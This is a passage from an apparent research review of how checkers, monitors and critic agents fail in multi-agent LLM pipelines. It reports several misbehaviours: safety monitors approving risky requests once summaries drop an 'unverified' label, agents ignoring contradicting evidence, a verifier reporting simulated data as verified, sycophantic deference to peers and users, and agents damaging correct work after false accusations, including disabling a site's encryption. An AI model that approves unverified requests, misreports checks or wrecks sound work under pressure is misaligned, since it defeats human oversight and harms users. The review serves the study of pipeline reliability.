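A checker further down the pipeline may never receive the evidence it needs, because agents shorten what they pass on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines notes with a claim that somebody has authorised a request, where the claim is labelled as unverified. In the test, a monitor at the end of the pipeline decided whether to approve each of 40 risky requests and 16 safe ones.

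With the label intact, the monitors approved almost none of the risky requests, but they also rejected many of the safe ones. The researchers then had a small model summarise the notes and another compress them for storage, which often reduced a note to a bare statement that the request had authorisation. Each monitor then approved between 57% and 81% of the risky requests and rejected none of the safe ones.

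A better summariser usually kept the wording about verification, but approval of risky requests remained high. Typical summaries stated the authorisation in the main clause and moved the warning to the end. Summarising also changed the length and tone of the notes, so the missing label may not account for the whole rise. Still, the result is a reason to send a checker the original message or a separate status field rather than rely on a summary to preserve the warning.

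### Detection along a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than the checker. They say a false figure becomes harder to find each time another agent reworks it, an effect they call the "hallucination snowball". They tested this on their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, using the 346 altered figures from 140 questions.

The first experiment applied two checks to each agent's output. One was gpt-4o, told to act as a forensic auditor but not given the filings. The other was a program that compared numbers with a set of reference figures.

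| Output checked | gpt-4o without the filings | Program with reference figures | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. Checking a growth rate requires working back to the figures behind it. Detection fell further when the writer produced the narrative, but changed little after the reviewer, which only edits.

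By the end of the pipeline, both checks missed 82 of the 346 errors. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline made these errors invisible because, they say, every error was detectable at the start. This is slightly overstated, since the two checks together missed 2.3% of errors in the researcher's output and found some of those only later.

Detection might also fall simply because some of the altered figures dropped out. The writer has only 300 to 500 words and cannot use every number. In a later run of the pipeline without checks, the altered figure was present in 96.8% of cases after the researcher agent, 92.2% after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer. It is unclear how much of the fall this explains, because the agents in that run used a different model. A deleted figure can also leave a false growth rate behind, which would be a disguised error of the kind Singh and Pawar describe.

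The program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so in most cases the later agents had left enough information in the finished report for a checker with the right figures to recognise that something was wrong.

### Five models without the filings

A better model might make up for missing evidence. In their second experiment, Singh and Pawar gave four more models the easiest version of the task, finding the altered figures in the researcher's output. Including gpt-4o, they had results for five sceptics, none of which had the filings.

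| Model | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% |
| gpt-4o | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% |

The four newly tested models found 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that moves by 10 points may look strange, whereas a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, because a model cannot work out the true figure by reasoning when the false one is equally plausible.

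The argument is sound for a perfectly plausible figure, but the experiment does not show how high detection can go. The best model scored 15 points above gpt-4o, and newer models may score higher. Some models may also have memorised figures from published filings. The paper gives no false alarm rates for the sceptics, so Qwen may lead partly because it flags more of everything. The prediction that Qwen would find only 60–65% of errors in the final report assumes that its detection rate would fall as gpt-4o's did.

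Smaller errors would probably be harder to find. When Singh and Pawar's script planted errors, it changed dollar amounts by at least 15%, but the false cost figure in their Boeing illustration is only 12.8% too high.

### What the gates could do that the end check could not

The third experiment compared a pipeline without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs. All agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gates and the end check used the same kind of number-matching program.

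| Measure | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced with the correct figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates and the end check differed in more than timing, although Singh and Pawar say that timing was the only difference and conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". A gate attached a correction that the next agent could use, whereas the end check could only record an error in a finished report. The end check therefore could not lower the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is presumably chance variation between runs.

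A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back with corrections, which would separate the effect of timing from the effect of being able to correct errors. Such a check might do quite well, since the program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of errors at the last stage. It would take more work, because the agents would have to redo their calculations and rewrite the text.

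The gates also differed greatly from a critic agent because they were ordinary code with access to the right figures. In the first experiment, the program's references included the researcher's message from before the script altered it, and the gates probably used the same references. A working pipeline would not have that original message, so a developer would need another way to get reliable figures from the filings. If a program could do that for every question, the pipeline might not need a research agent to copy the figures.

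The quality scores also need careful interpretation. The pipeline with gates scored 0.51 lower than the one with an end check. But the end-check pipeline scored 0.28 higher than the unchecked one, even though neither of these two corrected anything. The model that scored quality assessed only internal consistency, so a report got no credit for having the right numbers.

The comparison between gates and no checks is sound. Of the 210 errors that survived without checks, 163 did not survive with gates, and only 9 errors survived with gates but not without checks. A checker can prevent most planted errors from surviving when it has reliable reference figures and can correct a message before the next agent uses it. The experiment does not show whether the same corrections would work if made later, or whether a model without the figures could make them.

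### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive a chain of gates. If *s* is the share of errors that escape a gate, the survival rate is the product of these shares:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% escaped. The formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%, and Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the gates could not match because of rounding, units or formatting.

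The later gates caught few of the errors that the first gate missed. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors. If misses were independent, as multiplying the shares in this way assumes, the later gates would have caught about 48 of the remaining 85. They caught 5, which raised the total from 75.4% to 76.9%. One would expect this from three copies of the same program, since the later gates probably cannot read a number format that the first cannot read.

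The escape rates are also misleading because they include errors that were no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the altered figures, or about 85, remained when the third gate read the writer's text. The gate flagged 37 errors, which is 10.7% of the original 346 but about 43% of those still present. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. Errors do seem harder to catch in the finished narrative, but the third gate's 89.3% escape rate greatly exaggerates the drop in detection.

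A pipeline without gates checks nothing, so every share is 100% and the formula predicts that all errors survive, but 39.3% disappeared anyway. The formula's estimate for the gated pipeline was fairly close to the measured rate because two mistakes partly cancelled out. It ignores the overlap between the gates' misses, which makes the estimate too low, and it ignores the figures that drop out on their own, which makes the estimate too high.

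The advice to prioritize the first gate is better supported, at least for detecting errors. The support is weaker for removing them, because the larger drop came after the second gate. The analyst's output contained 92.2% of the altered figures without gates, 70.2% after the first gate and 24.6% after the second. The second gate found few new errors, but it repeated corrections that the analyst had not carried through, which may have helped. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with the first gate alone, so its separate contribution is unknown.

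### Checking the first step or the last

A check near the start of the financial pipeline had another advantage, because every planted error came from the first agent. The first two gates could not have caught an explanation invented by the writer agent, because they ran before it wrote anything. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation in *Sherlock* by planting faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. They replaced an agent's instructions, removed part of its input, or replaced its output, and collected over 15,000 runs on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks.

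Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later agent could correct them. Faults in the first step came second, since misreading the task there can affect everything that follows. Faults in the middle did the least damage, because later agents could often correct them. Steps that combined the work of several agents were more vulnerable than steps with a single input.

Ro and colleagues therefore place their first check on the last step, the second on the first step, and any others on the middle steps with the most inputs. This is almost the reverse of the advice from Singh and Pawar, who consider a check on the writer's output the least worthwhile. But Ro and colleagues measured how much harm a fault does at each step, while Singh and Pawar measured how well a program finds an early error as it moves along the chain. It makes sense both to compare copied figures with their source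 before any agent calculates with them and to check the final output for mistakes the last agent added.

Cost and running time affect how many steps a developer can check. Ro and colleagues found that a single check by a language model could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29, so developers have to choose which steps to check this way. Singh and Pawar's three code gates together added only about 0.9 seconds, so developers have little reason to limit their use where suitable reference data exist.

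### Predicting where added evidence will help

A developer could measure how each agent in a particular pipeline responds to errors, instead of using a fixed rule about first and last steps. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REPA, which runs the pipeline on the same question with and without a planted error. A model then compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed.

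As a simplified example, suppose an analyst's output usually changes by 0.8 times as much as its input, and a writer's by 0.5 times as much. A planted error that changes the analyst's input by 0.5 should then change the final report by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the writer ignored the analyst, the writer's factor would be 0 and the error would not reach the report.

REPA does the same with matrices, because it tracks four kinds of change at once: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. For each agent, one matrix describes how earlier messages combine to change its input, and another describes how that input changes its output. REPA multiplies the matrices along each path through the pipeline and adds up the results to get a prediction for the final answer.

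Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of pipeline running on three Qwen models. REPA's ranking of the test conditions by how strongly errors spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking (1 would be a perfect match). A simpler method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the changes, with average errors of 0.22–0.24 compared with 0.25–0.26. The scoring was not fully blind, because the model that scored the changes had received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

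A factual error in material shared by all agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. When only one agent receives the false statement, the others still have a clean version to compare it with.

The researchers then used REPA to choose one agent to receive passages retrieved from a collection of documents as extra evidence. Compared with no added evidence, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that models process. It also did better than giving the passages to the agents at the start of the pipeline, and used fewer tokens. Giving the passages to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to the chosen one. Doing so raised accuracy by 2 points on one model and by more on another, but lowered it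 by 4 points on the largest model.

These gains came from ordinary questions without planted errors, so they show where evidence improved the answers, not where it helped an agent catch a false message. Yu and colleagues also did not compare REPA's choice with a single agent picked at random, so some of the 19 points may come from having the passages anywhere in the pipeline.

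## Why do checkers approve work they should reject?

Even a checker that has the source documents and reviews the work early enough can approve a bad message. It may ignore evidence, never receive a warning, defer to a majority, or treat the problem as another agent's job. Adding checkers helps less than one might expect because models tend to miss the same things.

### Approval that carries no information

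A rubber stamp is a checker that approves nearly everything, so its approval carries little information. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 messages and 100 are wrong. It approves 95% of the correct messages (855) and 90% of the wrong ones (90). Of the 945 messages it approves, 9.5% are wrong, compared with 10% before the check. Its rejections are a little more informative, but 45 of the 55 are still false alarms.

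The approval rate alone does not show whether a checker is a rubber stamp. Suppose a rubber stamp approves 95% of messages, right or wrong, while a better checker approves 95% of the correct messages but only 10% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 messages were wrong, the better checker would approve 865, and about 1% of those would be wrong. If only 10 were wrong, the rubber stamp would approve 95.0% of the messages and the better checker 94.2%, too small a difference to tell them apart by counting approvals.

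Much of the evidence on how readily models approve work comes from AI reviewers of scientific papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers, each with a statement that the authors had not used AI. Four models gave 80–99% of the papers a "weak accept" or better. The other two, Haiku and Sonnet, did so for only 7–17%, so the models must have very different thresholds for approval. A developer who replaced a checker's model with another could therefore greatly change how much work it approves.

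A lenient checker can still be informative if it rates good work higher than bad work. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested this on papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted or rejected. Gemini 4 Argon rated a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Argon, apparently the same model, was one of the four lenient reviewers, so a higher pass mark might make it a useful checker.

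Ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 49% and 51%, so no pass mark would have helped. The same models' percentile scores, which place a paper relative to others, reached 66% and 72%. The models had evidently detected some differences in quality that their ratings did not reflect. It may therefore be worth asking a checker how a piece of work compares with others, as well as whether it is good enough.

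However, conference decisions are a noisy standard, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one human reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

### Evidence that no agent used

Ratings of papers show how often a checker approves, but not what it overlooked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for overlooked evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of "experts" for each question. Both systems answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code.

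The researchers did not plant the errors. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and find the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. Claude then recorded whether anything in the run had contradicted that error and how the agents responded.

| What happened | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The record contradicted the error before the run failed | 68 (72%) |
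| – no agent mentioned the contradiction | 41 |
| – an agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| – an agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 (31%) |
| Some response followed, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 |
| The response removed the error completely | 0 |

Agents ignored the contradiction in 60 of the 68 runs (88%), the total of two rows in the breakdown. In the one run missing from the breakdown, the evidence apparently never reached an agent. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that its agents were stuck in a loop. Its new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the loop, and the loop came back in a different form.

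Every run in the sample had failed, so these figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general. When an agent uses a contradiction to fix an error, the run has a good chance of succeeding, which would exclude it from the sample. The zero in the bottom row is close to guaranteed because the researchers defined the error as one whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error the agents completely removed.

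The agents did repair other errors. Humans had earlier marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the error later than they had in 11 of these. In most of those 11, the agents fixed the mistake the humans had marked and then failed because of a different one. Some agents may also have run out of time. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

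Using a language model as the annotator adds more uncertainty. Claude placed the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the humans looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, rather than the earliest error. But this comparison tests only where the error began. The 72% and the 88% rest on Claude's judgement alone, because the researchers had no human reading to compare it with.

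### One label for five different failures

Claude also labelled each run using MAST, a list of failure types from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). MAST groups failures into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verification. Claude assigned one of the verification failures, "incorrect verification", to 44 of the 95 runs. Wang and colleagues traced these 44 failures to five origins.

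| Origin of the error | Runs | What the verifier could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The belief behind the decision, against the web page or file |
| A made-up fact or result | 16 | Where the claim came from |
| A garbled handoff between agents | 6 | Whether the team was working on the user's question |
| A misread observation | 4 | The original observation |
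| A defective request | 2 | Whether the request itself made sense |

The right-hand column partly extends the researchers' own examples. It shows why an instruction to "verify the answer" may achieve little. A verifier that repeats a calculation from the same inputs will probably repeat a wrong decision too. In some CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave the team a garbled or different question, so a verifier could correctly confirm an answer to the wrong question.

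For made-up facts, a rule against storing any claim without a source would often have been the most direct fix. The annotation also suggests that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 70 of the 95 runs, but nobody reran the systems with such a judge. Some of the clinical judges in Ghafouri's experiment noted a contradiction and approved the run anyway, so seeing the evidence would not always have been enough.

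### Missing warnings and ignored warnings

In those runs, an agent's own input usually contained the contradiction. In other cases, the pipeline removes the warning before the checker reads the message, as with the summarised authorisation notes in *Silence Is Endorsement*. A more controlled test in the same paper kept the request and the claim of authorisation the same and changed only the words around the claim.

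The test covered 11 monitors, mostly open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Each decided whether to approve 40 requests that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. The table shows approval rates for four monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Claim labelled "unverified" | Claim with no label | Claim labelled "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
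| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The top three monitors treated a claim without a label almost exactly like a verified one. Such a monitor will approve a request if an earlier agent drops the label from an unverified claim. Qwen2.5 3B approved almost no requests without a claim and almost all requests with one, even when the label plainly called the claim unverified, so preserving the label would not have helped. Only five of the 11 monitors responded clearly to the label.

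Removing the label also removed the words that attributed the claim to a planning agent, so slightly more than one word changed. But attribution alone did little to reduce approvals. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the time when the claim was called "requester-reported", compared with 16% for "unverified" in the same set of tests.

Warnings disappeared most often when a model shortened notes for storage. Five models given this job lost the meaning of the warning in 36–90% of their notes, while five summarisers lost it in 10–13%. Putting the warning label back at the end of notes that had lost it lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but approval stayed well above the level for the original notes.

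Telling the models to accept only verified authorisation did not reliably fix the problem. It worked for two of the Qwen models, but it made a smaller Qwen model more sensitive to the missing label and led Llama to reject many safe requests with verified authorisation. Even the original label lowered Llama's approval of safe requests from 70% to 40%, so some of its apparent skill at rejecting risky requests was a general reluctance to approve.

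### Deference to the group

A checker that reads its peers' opinions before forming its own may adopt them. In *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a committee of agents answered medical questions after seeing simulated peers' answers, which came without reasons. When one peer gave an arbitrary wrong answer, the committee adopted it in none of 20 cases, but when two peers gave the same wrong answer, the committee adopted it in 15 of 40.

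The committee also adopted wrong answers more often when they were worded confidently (42% of 100 cases) than when they were hedged (14%). Telling the agents they were free to dissent cut adoption to about a fifth. That is encouraging for the Challenger, which relies on a similar instruction, although the instruction added in Gong and colleagues' experiment made no difference.

The timing of agreement also seems to matter. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared debates in which agents had agreed too early against debates that had reached the same round without this error. After early agreement, agents were more likely to ignore tool results and later corrections. Agents that started in the minority with the right answer more often gave in than persuaded the group. The link between early agreement and ignored corrections may not be causal, because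 a misleading question could produce both. Still, these results are a reason to have a checker write down its verdict before it reads the discussion.

Deference can be hard to see in individual verdicts. In *POIROT* (2026), agents investigated failures in their own pipeline and voted on which components were at fault. Agents that voted independently usually named the faulty component. Agents that first read a summary of everyone's suspicions often still named it, but also added the component their peers had mentioned most. In a pipeline that simulates a trading firm, 82% of votes by GPT-OSS 120B and 36% of votes by DeepSeek named both the faulty component and one that was not faulty. Each of these votes looked partly right, but almost every agent had added the same wrong component, so it received at least as many votes as the faulty one.

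Discussion can do little direct harm. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models determined the outcomes of 1,189 questions on which people had placed bets. They changed only 88 of their 3,567 votes after seeing one another's answers. GPT-4o, whose errors overlapped least with those of the other models, abandoned 26 correct answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek abandoned three correct answers and corrected nine wrong ones. The paper concludes that a majority with similar errors tends to persuade the most independent model to abandon correct answers. That is plausible, but a split of 26 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

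### Deference to the user

A checker may also agree with the person or agent whose claim it is judging. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong "sycophancy". *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how sycophancy develops in a group of models. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six small and medium-sized open models judged whether the user was correct. The models then saw one another's one-word verdicts and could change their own over several rounds.

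Accuracy fell as the discussion continued. The researchers then gave each model a ranking of its peers, based on how readily those peers had agreed with wrong users on other questions. The rankings raised the majority verdict's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and shifted influence from the small Llama models to the more reliable Qwen models. On 15 new subjects, the same rankings raised accuracy by 14 points.

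The design makes it hard to tell better judgement from a greater readiness to disagree. The user was always wrong, so a group that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, and there were no correct claims to measure false alarms on. The text explaining the rankings also referred to the user's "incorrect stance" in past cases, which may have hinted that the user was wrong. Random rankings generally reduced agreement with the user too, though by less than the real ones. So the real rankings probably helped, but by less than the full 10.5 points.

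The experiment measured deference to a user, while a checker in a pipeline usually judges another agent's work. An agent that submits its work with a note that everything is correct resembles the user in this experiment, but Kasprova and colleagues did not test that case.

### Review without responsibility

Agents can also properly approve a part of the work while nobody checks the whole. In one experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coders. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its safety score was the share of sepsis patients it caught.

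Teams did much worse than a single agent with three of the five Claude models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models it was 5 points or less. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Using a stronger model therefore does not reliably prevent the problem.

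The researchers then tried many ways of organising the checking:

- Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whoever did the reviewing. It also failed when the reviewers' instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system.
- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work on the sepsis task. Nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.
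- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked on three of the five models and gave uneven results on the other two.
- A safety lead combined with a safety document written by the manager was the most reliable arrangement. It closed the gap on the sepsis task for all five models. On the news task it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind the single agent.

The contrast between the safety lead and the coders who all shared responsibility fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Every agent except the safety lead could likewise leave a fault in another coder's module to someone else.

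Transcripts of the runs support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded whether any agent had run the assembled program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams without a safety lead did all three less often than single agents. Adjusting statistically for these behaviours shrank the average gap between teams and single agents by 84%. The adjustment cannot prove cause and effect, and on the news task these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety document seems to have worked differently, probably by making each coder more cautious, and it did not lead agents to test more.

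No module is faulty by itself, so a reviewer of one module may be right to approve it. This problem differs from ignoring a contradiction, and a better reviewer in the same position would not solve it. Unlike a critic, the safety lead could also repair the work, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that power from the effect of having one agent in charge.

However, the scores partly reflect a trade-off between two goals that no team could meet at once. Teams were meant to catch 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient, but with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, catching that many would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. Teams that missed more patients had usually saved more money, as they were also instructed to do. All the agents were Claude models, so it is unclear whether other models would respond the same way to a safety lead.

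### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Several checkers can cover for one another only if they miss different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

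Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, measured what this does to a panel of checkers. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, then compared these reviews with the original human ones. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another human's did, but the eight together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

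The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how this can happen. Suppose *k* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent reviewers:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent reviewers, or 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3). A hundred would be equivalent to only about 3.3, because averaging cannot remove an error that they all make. The 0.3 is an illustration. Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

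Discussion brought the models' ratings closer together but did not remove their shared errors. The models read the authors' replies, discussed the papers and received a decision from a model acting as area chair, the role that settles disagreements between reviewers. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), a news report on the study, adds that the ratings came no closer to the human ones.

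In the same report, nine models also decided whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Unanimity was therefore a poor sign that the models were right, especially when they had all relied on reviews with the same gaps. The researchers tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

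These results use human reviews as the standard, and humans miss things too. The main count of missed weaknesses excludes problems that only the models found. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The two findings are compatible because an AI review can be better overall and still omit a flaw that most other AI reviews also omit. When a pipeline uses several checkers, the overlap in what they miss matters more than their average quality, because an error that all of them miss will pass however good they are otherwise.

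Checkers may also be lenient because they favour work from their own model family. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this by having judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assess what AI-written reviews of scientific papers had detected. For three systems that reviewed astrophysics papers, the judge from the same family as the reviewer was no more generous than the others, and after adjustment it credited the reviews with 1.0 to 2.7 points fewer detections.

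That test could not detect a preference shared by all three judges, such as one for a certain writing style. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to suspect one. It found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Language models already write the messages in a pipeline, so a checker with such a preference would lean towards approving them whether or not they were right.

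## When do a checker's objections do more harm than good?

A checker does net harm when its objections spoil more work than they repair. Whether that happens depends on how common errors are, how often the checker raises false alarms, and how other agents respond to objections.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of wrong messages and 10% of correct ones. It flags 40 of the wrong messages and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right.

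The table shows how the same checker performs as errors become rarer.

| Wrong messages per 1,000 | Wrong messages flagged | Correct messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Experimenters often plant errors in half or more of their runs, so their results resemble the top row. In ordinary use, most of the same checker's objections might be wrong. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms also helps more than catching more errors. With 50 wrong messages, raising the detection rate to 100% would make 34% of the objections right, while halving the false alarm rate would make 46% right.

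Developers may not know their critics' false alarm rate. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that in a working system, errors got past every critic and reached the user in 41 of 522 sessions (7.9%). It gives no false alarm rate, because nobody had recorded whether the work that critics rejected was correct. The paper argues that retries undo false alarms, since the critics eventually approve valid work. But that assumes the work is still valid after the agent revises it to satisfy the critic.

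### What agents do with a false alarm

Agents often damage correct work when someone tells them it is wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks. In each task, a message or file falsely blamed the agent's finished, correct work for a later problem. The agent had records that supported the work but could not get the facts needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

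Agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and in 60% with MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that a website had no replacement security certificate, then removed the existing one anyway and disabled the site's encrypted connections.

In the example with 50 errors, the difference between these rates determines whether the checker helps or harms. Assume that agents repair 20 of the 40 errors the checker flags, since the terminal agents repaired roughly half of the errors they had found themselves. If 12.5% of the 95 false alarms led to damage, about 12 correct messages would become wrong, and the pipeline would still have fewer errors than it would without the checker. At 60%, about 57 would become wrong, and the pipeline would have more errors.

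This is only an illustration, because Mao and colleagues designed their accusations to invite damage, and the accusers were people or project files rather than critic agents. An ordinary critic's mistaken objection may be easier to resist, but an attacker can deliberately provoke false alarms, for example with forged approvals.

With two of the models, agents had damaged the work in 42% of runs. The share fell to 13% under a rule that required agents to have new, checkable evidence before reversing any verified work. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in lowered it to 11%. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results do not show how often these safeguards would have blocked a justified correction.

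A false alarm can also do harm without any rewriting, if a gate withholds the flagged message. Gong and colleagues found that detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the lost accuracy. But agents rely on the correct messages, so such a gate needs a low false alarm rate too.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for weighing rescued failures against spoiled successes. It compares the same tasks with and without a critic, using three quantities:

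- *p* is the share of tasks that fail without the critic.
- *r* is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d* is the share of the original successes that become failures with the critic.

Out of all tasks, the critic rescues a share *p* × *r* and spoils a share (1 − *p*) × *d*. The difference is its net effect:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The critic helps when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Adding *p* × *d* to both sides gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the break-even failure rate is

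*d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

In the example with 1,000 messages, *r* is the detection rate times the share of flagged errors that agents repair, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If 60% of false alarms lead to damage, *d* is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the break-even rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or 13%. Only 5% of the messages are wrong, so the checker does more harm than good. If 12.5% of false alarms lead to damage, the break-even rate falls to 3% and the checker helps.

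Vasudev and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in a pilot with 50 tasks. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and failed 89% of the time without a critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The break-even rate was therefore 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82. Since 0.89 is higher, the formula predicts a gain:

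0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

That is about 4.5 percentage points, close to the pilot's reported 4.7. The critic spoiled more than half of the successes but still helped overall, because there were so few of them. Having so few successes also makes *d* uncertain. The published rates are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each, with 9 of 16 successes spoiled and 16 of 134 failures rescued.

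Across all 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The researchers recommend running a pilot of this kind before deploying a critic.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The experiments used single agents that worked through tasks step by step. The critic was a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict whether a run would fail. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The warning asked the agent to reconsider but did not identify a mistake.

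The critic had a reported AUROC of 0.94, meaning a 94% probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

The table shows success rates without the critic and the range across four versions of the critic, which combined each of the two kinds of intervention with raw or adjusted risk scores. HotPotQA questions require facts from several sources, and GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files.

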